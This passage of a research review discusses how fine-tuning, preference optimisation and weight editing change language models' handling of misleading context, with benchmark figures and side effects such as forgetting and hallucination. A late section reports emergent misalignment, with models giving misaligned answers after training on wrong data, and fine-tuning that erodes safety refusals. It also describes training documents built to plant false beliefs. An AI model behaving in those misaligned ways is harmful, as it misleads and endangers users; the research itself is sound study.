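It can, especially if every hint in its training points to a wrong answer. In one experiment, this kind of training cut a small Llama model's accuracy with correct hints from 78.5% to 56.4%, below the 70.9% the trained model scored with no hint. Including correct hints and irrelevant text in the training prevented the loss.

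### The right response depends on what the model knows

In *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) describe how an ideal model would respond to different kinds of context. They count an answer as known if the model gives it correctly without any context.

| Context | If the model knows the answer | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the right answer | Right answer | Right answer |
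| Contains the right answer and a distractor | Right answer | Right answer |
| Altered to support another answer | The altered answer | The altered answer |
| None | Right answer | "Unanswerable" or a wrong answer |
| Irrelevant | Right answer | Same response as with no context |

Shaier and colleagues reason that relevant context, even when altered, should override a model's memory, because facts change and the memory may be out of date.

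True but misleading context belongs in the last row. It is easily mistaken for altered context, but a model that treats the two alike will handle one of them wrongly. If the prompt says that Jamalzadeh's first wife was German, the sentence is false but relevant, so by this standard the model should accept it. If the prompt says that his second wife was German, the model should answer the question about his first wife as if the sentence were absent.

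Researchers also disagree about the last row. When Wang and colleagues told models to abstain if no context applied, correct answers to questions with a true distractor fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, although the models had answered all of those questions correctly without context. The models were mostly obeying the instruction, but Shaier and colleagues would count these abstentions as failures. A trainer has to choose between the two standards before writing training examples.

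Shaier and colleagues also tested 15 question-answering systems with distractors, which were strings of words that a search had selected to make the right answer less probable. They report that the systems most easily disrupted by distractors were often the best at following altered context, perhaps because they attend to everything in the prompt. That pattern would make a trade-off hard to avoid, but the published figures only partly support it. Across six older models, the correlation between accuracy with distractors and the rate of following altered context is −0.73 on known science questions and +0.79 on known medical questions. Six models are too few for either figure to be firm, but the results give little reason to think that more resistance always means less use of context.

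### When ignoring all context would pay

The English averages that Shafiei and colleagues report for *TruthTrap* give a rough idea of how much useful context is worth. A model that ignored all context would score 48.27%, compared with 96.77% for using a helpful explanation and 22.77% for using a misleading hint. If a share $m$ of prompts contains a hint and the rest contain an explanation, their average accuracy is

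$$96.77(1-m) + 22.77m = 96.77 - 74.00m$$

This equals 48.27 when

$$m = \frac{96.77 - 48.27}{96.77 - 22.77} = \frac{48.50}{74.00} \approx 65.5\%$$

Ignoring all context would therefore raise the models' scores only if more than about two thirds of the added sentences were misleading. If one in ten were, the models would score 89% by using context and 48% by ignoring it.

The threshold is 54% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75% for GPT-4o, though the two models score similarly without context. Hints mislead GPT-4o less often, so ignoring them would help it less.

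The calculation assumes that each prompt contains only one added sentence. Search systems usually return several passages, so a model that ignored them all could miss one that answers the question.

A similar calculation applies to training that makes a model only partly resistant. Suppose it raises accuracy with misleading context by $g$ points and lowers accuracy with helpful context by $l$ points. The training pays when

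$$mg > (1-m)\,l, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad m > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

### A shortcut that would fail on good explanations

A model fine-tuned only on *TruthTrap* questions with misleading hints could learn the shortcut mentioned earlier and reject whichever option the added text supports. This would be worse than ignoring the text, because the model would still rely on it but draw the opposite conclusion.

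By the earlier rough estimate, the models know about 31% of the answers and guess the rest. A model that rules out the hinted option and guesses among the other three would score

$$0.31 + \frac{0.69}{3} = 0.54$$

Accuracy with misleading hints would then be 54%, higher than the 48% without context, so a test that included only hints would make the training appear to solve the problem completely. But when the prompt contains the explanation about Josephine, the same rule would eliminate Switzerland. Accuracy with explanations would fall from 97% to about 31% if the model applied the rule only to questions it could not answer, and to nearly zero if it always applied it.

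These figures are untested predictions, but they suggest two signs that a trained model may be using the shortcut. The first is that it scores higher with misleading hints than with no context. The second is that it scores lower with correct explanations than with no context. The second is stronger evidence, because a model that either followed or ignored the explanations would not score lower.

### Training on good and bad hints together

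Training for both goals dates back to at least 2022, when Li and colleagues introduced KAFT (knowledge-aware fine-tuning). They trained models to follow relevant context, even when it contradicted what the models had memorized, and to resist irrelevant context. They counted a passage as irrelevant if it did not support an answer to the question, so the definition includes true but misleading context. According to the survey by Shaier and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that irrelevant passages interfered most when they shared the question's general topic.

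*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compared balanced training with training on misleading hints alone. Its benchmark, MIST, contains 1,000 questions in four versions: with no context, a hint towards a wrong answer, a matching hint towards the right answer, or irrelevant text. The hints imitate sources such as search results, answer keys, lecture notes and users' opinions. Even GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% without context to 86.1% with misleading hints.

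The misleading hints had to state or strongly imply a wrong answer, and the annotators' checks did not require them to be true. Many are therefore closer to false statements than to true but misleading context.

For training, Sun and colleagues looked for separate questions that a model answered correctly without context but wrongly with a misleading hint. They paired a right response $r^+$ with the model's own wrong response $r^-$ and applied direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $z$, the loss is

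$$L(z) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r^+ \mid z)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^+ \mid z)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r^- \mid z)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^- \mid z)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the right response becomes more probable, and the wrong one less probable, than under the starting model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In the misleading-only version, $z$ always contained a misleading hint. In the balanced version, called SCOPE, the researchers used the same pair of responses with all four kinds of prompt, in equal proportions. They also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the right responses with the same four kinds of prompt.

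| Accuracy in percent | No context | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 |
| Llama, balanced SFT | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 |
| Llama, misleading-only DPO | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 |
| Llama, balanced DPO (SCOPE) | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, balanced SFT | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 |
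| Qwen3-4B, misleading-only DPO | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, balanced DPO (SCOPE) | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 |

Misleading-only training seems to have taught Llama something like the avoidance shortcut. Afterwards, its accuracy was 14.5 points lower with a correct hint than with no context. Ignoring hints would have made the two scores equal. Irrelevant text hardly affected the score, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. Most likely, Llama often treated a hint as evidence against the answer it supported. It did not do so consistently, because misleading hints still lowered its accuracy by 7.6 points.

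Qwen3-4B did not show this reversal, since correct hints still raised its accuracy above its score without context after the same training. The experiment used a single random seed, so the difference between the two models might not appear in a repeat.

Misleading-only training raised Llama's accuracy with misleading hints by 8.9 points and lowered its accuracy with correct hints by 22.1 points. By the earlier formula, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than 71% of hints were misleading. For Qwen3-4B, the threshold is 13%. Balanced DPO did not reduce accuracy with correct hints in either model, so it would improve overall accuracy even if misleading hints were rare.

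Sun and colleagues argue that their method teaches a model when to trust context, but the training doesn't strictly require this. The preferred response is the same for all four prompts and is usually taken from a correct answer the model gave without context. A model could therefore do well in training by ignoring every hint. The examples with correct hints penalise the model for avoiding the answer the hint supports, but they don't teach it to use a hint when it doesn't know the answer.

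The models still used correct hints after balanced DPO. These hints raised Llama's accuracy by 9.0 points before the training and 8.0 points after it. For Qwen3-4B, the gains were 3.6 and 3.1 points. Training that explicitly rewards the use of context would need questions the model cannot answer without it. Grft's training set includes such questions, and Grft barely reduced accuracy when the context was helpful.

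A test without helpful context can hide the difference between misleading-only and balanced DPO. On 300 arithmetic problems from GSM-IC, each with an irrelevant sentence, Llama's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 90.0% after misleading-only DPO and to 90.7% after balanced DPO.

### Better recall can come with less use of the prompt

Training could also make a model resist misleading context by strengthening its reliance on memory. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this risk in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, using methods that help a model state facts it has already learned. Some adjust the model's internal states, while others choose each token by comparing sets of probabilities, for example from different layers. None of them changes the weights, so the results apply to fine-tuning and weight editing only by analogy.

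The researchers measured factual accuracy partly with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test. To measure context-faithfulness, they put altered facts in the prompt and asked questions that required combining them. One prompt includes the statements that Stan Lee created the television programme WWE Velocity and that the official language of the United States is German. The model must then name the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen, and the expected answer is German.

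| Llama-2-7B-Chat | TruthfulQA (MC1 score) | Questions with altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.6% | 68.5% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 52.3% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 51.9% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 26.7% |

TruthX improved factual accuracy the most and reduced context-faithfulness the most. Bi and colleagues attribute the loss of faithfulness to overconfidence in stored knowledge. They found that the methods raised the logits of stored answers and lowered those of the new answers in the prompt, which fits their explanation.

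ITI and DoLa, however, both reduced context-faithfulness by about 16 points without improving this measure of factual accuracy. DoLa did raise a second TruthfulQA score from 54.6% to 60.8%, but ITI barely changed it. Part of the loss in context-faithfulness may therefore come from general disruption of the model's reasoning. Testing the models on similar questions with accurate facts in the prompt would help to show whether it does.

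The altered facts are false, so rejecting them is not always a fault. But a real document may contradict a model's memory because a fact has changed, such as who holds an office. A model trained to rely on its memory might resist the sentence about Jamalzadeh's second marriage but also reject an accurate update.

### Tests that reward following the context

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, introduced a benchmark of about 4,900 questions that checks for neglect of context in three ways.

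| Context | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | The question compares carpooling and public transport in Dallas in 2009, but the figures are for 2015 | "Unknown" |
| Inconsistent | Two documents give different names for the tiger in *Life of Pi* | "Conflict" |
| Counterfactual | The question asks why a branch floats, and the text claims that wood is magnetic | Wood is magnetic |

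In the Dallas example, as in the question about Nebraska's minimum wage, the figures are for the wrong year. Not all the unanswerable contexts are like this. A language model made these contexts by removing the supporting evidence from existing passages and sometimes adding sentences to keep the text coherent. Annotators confirmed that the answer was missing, but that does not guarantee that the remaining text was true or that it pointed to a wrong answer.

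The prompt tells models to answer only from the context, so a model that always answered from memory would do badly on all three parts. Ming and colleagues tested 18 models released up to September 2024. For the best model from each of seven organisations, combined scores across the three parts ranged from 30.3% to 76.8%. Larger models were not necessarily more faithful to the context.

The combined score would not reliably show whether a remedy for misleading context had worked. A model trained to reject false claims might lose points on the counterfactual part, while one trained to notice the wrong year might gain points on the unanswerable part. The benchmark also has no category for accurate passages that answer the question. A trainer using it would need to report the three parts separately and add questions with ordinary helpful context, where training Llama only on misleading context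 did the most damage.

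## What other side effects does fine-tuning have?

Training a model to resist distractors could also make it forget other skills, invent more answers, absorb claims that its training text warns against, or behave less safely. Only forgetting has clearly appeared in distractor training. The evidence for the other three comes from other kinds of fine-tuning. The risk depends largely on how the trainer writes the examples.

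### Why a narrow task can erase other skills

A model's tasks share the same weights, and the loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) covers only the training answers. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of that loss, the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss on an earlier task. A training step of size $\alpha$ moves the weights by $-\alpha g_{\text{new}}$, which changes the loss on the earlier task by about

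$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha \, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

In a model with two weights, where $g_{\text{new}} = (1, 2)$, $g_{\text{old}} = (1, -1)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the step lowers the new loss by about 0.5 and raises the old one by about 0.1. A trainer who tests only the new task would miss the increase in the old loss.

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at earlier tasks even when the training answers are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that produces one token. In this analysis, supervised fine-tuning fits the style of the training answers as well as their meaning, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. A training set that always puts the Jamalzadeh answer in the same unusual words would therefore teach the model that wording along with the right country,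 and learning the wording could cause errors on earlier tasks.

### Low-rank adapters forget less, but can also learn less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, updating either all its weights or only low-rank adapters (LoRA). They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

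| Training data | Score after full fine-tuning | Score after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Coding questions and answers | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Python code | 54.5% | 61.7% (rank 256) |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 55.9% | 56.7% (rank 256) |
| Mathematical web pages | 61.3% | 61.6% (rank 256) |

LoRA reduced forgetting a great deal after training on code but hardly at all after training on mathematics. Some of the benefit came from learning less. When trained on coding questions, models using LoRA at rank 64 scored 41.7% on a programming test after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. But LoRA at rank 256 matched that peak and still caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

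*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirms that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but at high learning rates LoRA forgot more. A trainer can also penalise changes to the adapter that would weaken the model's earlier abilities. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), such a penalty reduced forgetting by roughly 4 percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA, although stronger penalties slowed learning.

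### Reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, comparing SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). They tried dozens of settings to compare models with similar accuracy on the new task. As that accuracy rose, the RL models' scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. The SFT models' scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

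Forgetting closely followed how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the starting model:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right) = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Averaged over prompts, this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

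Suppose a model answers the Jamalzadeh question with "Switzerland" 40% of the time, "She was Swiss" 10% of the time and "Germany" 50% of the time. RL that rewards both correct answers would tend to keep their four-to-one ratio. Once 98% of the model's answers are right, its divergence from the original model is 1.27. SFT on examples that all say "She was Swiss" might instead produce that wording 96% of the time and each of the other answers 2% of the time. This model is just as accurate, but its divergence is 2.58.

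Shenfeld and colleagues traced RL's advantage to its use of the model's own answers. A method that trained only on the model's correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot about as little as ordinary RL. A preference method that also used wrong answers, but trained on text the model hadn't written, forgot about as much as SFT. A trainer could apply this by sampling several responses to each distractor prompt and training on the correct ones, provided the model sometimes answers correctly.

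The explanation is less settled than the result. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that supported the same model's answers to science questions. RL preserved about 68% of these heads and SFT about 52%, yet the RL model had the larger divergence. But they measured divergence on older tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started RL from the SFT model, so their experiment did not compare RL and SFT from the same starting point.

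RL can also cause forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found severe forgetting when models learned several tasks in sequence, so even if one round of distractor training succeeds, the model may lose skills in later rounds.

The distractor experiments are consistent with this pattern. SFT on NoisyInstruct lowered scores on many tasks, while Su and colleagues' RL training left general instruction following intact. But the experiments used different data and settings, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the training method.

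### A medical comparison that does not prove forgetting

A specialised model can score lower than a general one without its specialised training being the cause. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 104 radiology questions. Llama3-Med42-70B, a clinically fine-tuned model, scored 72%, while the general Llama3.3-70B scored 76%. The two models are built on different versions of Llama, which could also explain the gap.

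The gap is only four questions, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The names suggest that the medical model started from an older version of Llama, so this does not compare one model before and after training. Other pairs show the opposite result.

| Correct answers out of 104, without search | Medical model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 75 | 79 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 70 | 65 |
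| Gemma, 27 billion weights | 74 | 68 |
| Gemma, 4 billion weights | 58 | 48 |

Even the 70-billion-parameter pair reversed rank when Wind and colleagues added ordinary search results. The medical model then answered 78 questions correctly and the general model answered 76.

Wider evidence on clinical models is weak too. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and rated 25 at high risk of bias and one at low risk. A convincing test of whether distractor training causes forgetting would compare the same model before and after training, on subjects the training left out.

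### Teaching new facts can make a model less reliable about old ones

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Fine-tuning on facts the model has never learned could encourage hallucination, because it trains the model to give answers that its stored knowledge does not support.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S, using questions drawn from Wikidata. They first asked the model each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as highly known if its most probable answer was right every time. Then they fine-tuned the model on different kinds of facts and tested it on other questions, with no added context.

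| Facts in the training set | Highly known facts, stopped early | Highly known facts, 50 passes | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Known, but not reliably | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Natural mixture | 98.0% | 95.5% | 43.5% | 41.8% |

After 50 passes through the unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known facts wrong. Stopping early prevented most of the damage because, after five to ten passes, the model had learned most of the known examples in mixed training sets but only a few of the unknown ones.

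Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear formula. If $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts, then

$$\text{accuracy in percent} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

By the earlier rough estimate, about 31% of the answers in *TruthTrap* are known to models. For a training set with that mixture, the formula predicts 39.2% accuracy if the model fits only the known facts and 33.4% if it also fits the unknown ones. These figures are for PaLM 2-S on Gekhman and colleagues' test, so they show only the likely direction of the effect for *TruthTrap*.

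Another result from *TruthTrap* suggests that many of its facts are new to the models. When Shafiei and colleagues showed models the correct English explanations by themselves, the models labelled only 33.7% of them true and were uncertain about roughly half. Uncertainty can reflect caution as well as ignorance, but a trainer should not assume that the models have already learned these facts.

The risk is greatest when the prompt contains only a hint, the training answer is "Switzerland", and the model has never learned about Josephine. Examples that include the explanation should be safer, since the answer is in the prompt. For the rest, the trainer could either remove examples that rely on facts the model doesn't know or change their answer to "insufficient information". Removing such examples protected accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' longer training runs.

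A fine-tuned model can also give newly learned answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became much more probable even in irrelevant contexts. After training on *TruthTrap*, a model might answer "Switzerland" too often when asked about other writers.

Distractor training may also increase hallucination, but this remains an inference. Amiraz and colleagues trained models to give the right answer even when no passage contained it, and accuracy rose on new questions. Any added hallucination was evidently too small to cancel that gain, but their tests always included passages, so they would not show whether the models had become less reliable without passages.

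### Models can learn a claim from a warning against it

In 2026, researchers described a failure they call *negation neglect*, in which a model trained on text that marks a claim as false comes to treat the claim as true. They generated documents that presented six false claims as fact, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. They then added several sentences before and after each document to warn that it was fabricated.

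They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the documents and measured how often its answers to a range of questions reflected the claim.

| Training documents | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as fact | 92.4% |
| Same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Warnings plus the true version of events | 39.9% |

The warnings had almost no effect during training, but they worked in a prompt. When the researchers put the same documents with warnings in the untrained model's context, belief was only 15.3%.

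Wording made a large difference. When documents denied the claim in the same sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for another, that an invented man worked as a dentist. The model still tended to fill in "dentist" when completing sentences about him. Excluding words related to dentistry from the training loss cut the 7% figure to 1.6%.

The researchers suggest that training favours solutions in which the model accepts the claim. They trained a smaller model on the documents with warnings while also training it to deny the claim in conversation. It learned to do both, which shows that a model can fit the documents without accepting the claim. But when they removed the denials and continued training on the documents, belief quickly returned.

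### Would the label "misleading" carry the same risk?

A trainer might write, "The following hint is misleading: Jamalzadeh married a German student in 1931." If the model ignored the warning and learned the rest, it would learn a true fact, but it would also strengthen the link between Jamalzadeh and Germany without learning that the marriage was his second. Other training sets often contain false distractors, so the same failure there could teach the model falsehoods.

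Training text can mislead even when its figures are accurate. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) examined models trained on a misleading claim from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Misleading wording about arrests led models to state that people had been arrested for arson, even when the training text gave the accurate number, 24, instead of the inflated one. In a separate game about capital cities, training on true statements restored the correct facts but did not undo the effect of false training on the models' decisions. Checking that each training sentence is true would therefore not be enough, and testing a trained model only on the facts could miss lasting damage.

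Ordinary SFT on distractors should carry less risk than training on whole documents, because the hint is in the prompt and the loss covers only the answer. A short, unpublished test by the negation neglect researchers supports this. They described the false claim in the user's message, excluded that message from the loss, and trained the model to produce the usual document as its reply. The model did not learn the claim at all, presumably because it could reproduce the claim from the prompt without storing it in its weights.

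The risk may be higher when the target response comments on the hint, as in methods that train a model to judge each passage before answering. To reduce it, the trainer could write "Margaret Egert was his second wife; his first wife, Josephine, was Swiss" instead of attaching a general warning to the hint. This wording states the correct relation, so it contains nothing false for the model to learn if it ignores a warning. The experiments described so far have not tested whether such warnings cause negation neglect in distractor training.

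### Harmless training data can weaken safety

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can erode this behaviour, as it can other skills. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, can harm a model's safeguards. The 2026 paper proposes a training method that looks for weights at which safety scores stay high even after the weights change moderately. In Mistral and Qwen models, the method preserved more of those scores during later training on Alpaca. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model cannot easily use this method, because it changes the original safety training.

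Betley and colleagues (2025) reported a less intuitive problem, *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful material in one narrow area may behave harmfully on unrelated questions. Distractor training normally contains no such material, but Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues found a similar effect with data that is merely wrong (*Knowingly Wrong*, 2026).

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated test questions. After training on the most wrong answers, it did so over 60% of the time, with little loss of general ability. The model gave wrong answers in the subject it was trained on, but still assigned true answers a higher probability when choosing between options.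 The researchers suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment, but they show only a correlation.

They then changed single facts from recent news, which is closer to an ordinary update. They wrote two kinds of training data for each of 12 false outcomes. One came from instructions to assert the outcome and never acknowledge that it was false, and the other described a coherent world in which the outcome had happened. The coherent version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Filtering the data for harmful content would not have helped, because the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets.

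Distractor training should mostly avoid this conflict because its target answers are correct, but a true correction can also contradict a model's stored knowledge. If a model is confident that Jamalzadeh's first wife was German, training it to say "Switzerland" without explanation might create the same inconsistency. Including the explanation may reduce this problem. Labelling a true hint "false" when the model has learned that it is true might also create an inconsistency, which the trainer can avoid by using the label "true, but about his second wife".

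In the closest evidence from distractor training, SFT did not worsen one model's scores on Lee and colleagues' tests for signs of harmful goals. These scores give no sign of emergent misalignment in that model, but they do not show whether it would still refuse dangerous requests.

To find out, a trainer could compare refusals before and after training, both on ordinary harmful requests and on requests that include a misleading hint. Testing requests with hints matters because misalignment can depend on the prompt. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixing in ordinary data hid misalignment from general tests, but the models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the training examples.

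## What side effects does weight editing have?

Editing a fact into a model can make the model easier to distract. After a single ROME edit, GPT-J favoured the right answer to questions about other subjects only 30% of the time when the prompt repeated the edited fact, compared with 62% before the edit. Edits can also damage related facts, and a long series of them can destroy a model's general abilities. Later fine-tuning often erases the edits.

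### An edited subject attracts too much attention

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of editing GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in New York instead of Paris. The edited model completes "Eiffel Tower is located in" with "New York", as intended. But if the prompt mentions the tower and then asks about the pyramids, which the model placed in Egypt before the edit, it tends to put them in New York too.

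The researchers inserted 1,683 false facts, one at a time, and measured locality in three ways. The first test uses a prompt about another subject, such as "The Louvre Museum is located in". The second puts the edited sentence about the Eiffel Tower before the same prompt. The third uses a prompt about a different fact about the tower, such as its colour. A model passes if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one. SADR is the researchers' fix, explained below.

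| Percent passed | Another subject | Another subject, after the edited sentence | Different fact about the edited subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME with SADR | 80.9 | 49.4 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME with SADR | 83.2 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
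| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT with SADR | 83.0 | 45.6 | 35.4 |

The added sentence is false and distracts even an unedited model, so the edit causes only part of the loss in the second test. The sentence lowers GPT-J's score by 20 points without editing and by 50 after editing with ROME. It lowers Llama-3's score by 23 points without editing, 30 after ROME and 52 after MEMIT. The first test, the usual check on locality, detects very little of this damage.

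As noted earlier, an edit about Jamalzadeh's first wife could also change the answer about his second, and the low scores on the third test suggest that this kind of error is common. An edited model might therefore do better on the *TruthTrap* question but worse on almost every other question about Jamalzadeh.

### Why the attention shifts, and a partial fix

ROME changes only a feed-forward matrix, yet much of the damage passes through the attention heads. When Wang, Tang and colleagues copied the attention outputs of six neighbouring layers from the edited GPT-J into the original model, the right answer's probability fell by up to 3.7 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the whole edit. When they restored the original attention pattern in ten layers of the edited model, the probability of the inserted answer fell by 54% in one test and 90% in the other.

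The likely cause is that ROME's search for the new value accepts any vector that makes the new answer probable. The vector can do this by changing what the attention heads pick up from the name, or by making the heads attend to the name much more strongly, which produces the new answer almost regardless of the question.

In another experiment with 100 edits, the researchers stopped the search from exploiting the attention pattern. For about half of the facts, the edit still succeeded every time, and the score on the second locality test rose from 16% to 40%. For the other half, success fell from 98% to 71%. Some facts evidently need the extra attention for the edit to succeed. The experiment inserted only false facts, and true facts that the model has never learned might not need it.

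SADR (selective attention drift restriction) adds a penalty to the search:

$$L_{\text{SADR}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h \in H_\ell} \mathrm{KL}\left(a_{\ell,h} \,\|\, a'_{\ell,h}\right)$$

Here $a_{\ell,h}$ is the distribution of attention over the prompt for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ before the edit, and $a'_{\ell,h}$ is the distribution after it. The set $H_\ell$ contains only heads that now give the subject more attention than any head in that layer did before. If the highest share in a layer was 30%, the penalty applies to a head that rises to 45% but not to one that rises from 5% to 20%.

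The fix helped with every model and editor in the main comparison, but it rarely brought scores close to those of the unedited model. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, ROME cut the score on the second test from 58% to 9%, and SADR raised it only to 35%. The fix also made edits slightly less likely to work with reworded prompts. Wang, Tang and colleagues report that this drop was under 3%, although one of their results shows a drop of 3.6 points.

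These results come from prompts that repeat the inserted fact. The *TruthTrap* hint about Margaret Egert mentions Jamalzadeh but doesn't repeat the fact about his first wife, Josephine, so it might cause the same problem less strongly. A fair test would be to edit in the fact about Josephine, put the hint in the prompt and then ask about a different writer.

### Consequences that an edit misses

Changing one fact often means that others should change too. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) credit Cohen and colleagues with introducing the concept of these *ripple effects*.

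In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when the changes an edit implies fail to follow. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both small and old by current standards. In a *knowledge conflict*, an earlier edit survives a later one that should have overruled it. For example, one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and a later edit changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The second edit implies that Jacques is no longer Marie's husband.

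In GPT-J, the second edit reduced the probability of the outdated answer by 97% with ordinary fine-tuning and by 61% with MEND, which trains another network to produce the weight changes. With ROME and MEMIT, the probability hardly changed. Both methods attach a fact to the name of its subject, so an edit to Jacques does not affect the answer to a question that starts from Marie.

Another pair of edits changed the language of *Hamlet* to French and then Shakespeare's writing language to German. Neither edit concerned who wrote *Hamlet*, but the probability that GPT-J would name *Hamlet* as Shakespeare's notable work fell by 81% with ROME, 65% with MEMIT and 90% with fine-tuning.

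*Knowledge distortion* occurs when editing one answer to a question makes a model less likely to give other correct answers. Joe Biden was born in Scranton and in America, so a model asked where he was born should give some probability to both. To test for distortion, Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced one correct answer with a wrong one, reversed the edit, and checked whether the other correct answers had become less probable.

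| GPT-J: right answers that became less probable | Wrong answer similar to the right ones | Wrong answer unlike the right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| MEND | 91.0% | 87.6% |
| ROME | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| MEMIT | 56.9% | 72.0% |
| MEMIT, several right answers at once | 2.5% | 3.8% |

The measure counts any fall in probability, however small. Random changes would lower about half of the probabilities, so MEMIT's 57% is weak evidence of damage, but the figures above 90% are hard to explain by chance.

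The last row shows the researchers' remedy, which inserts three right answers together. It almost eliminated the problem, but the share of successful edits fell from 99.7% to 80.3% when the wrong answer was unlike the right ones. The question of whom Jamalzadeh married also has two right answers, Josephine and Margaret Egert. Inserting only Josephine might make the model less likely to mention Egert, so an editor should probably insert both.

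### How many edits a model can take

Gu and colleagues tested edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarising and recognising names. KN, a method that finds and alters neurons linked to a fact, cut LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks after a single edit that changed less than 1% of the weights. With ROME, scores fluctuated and declined as edits accumulated.

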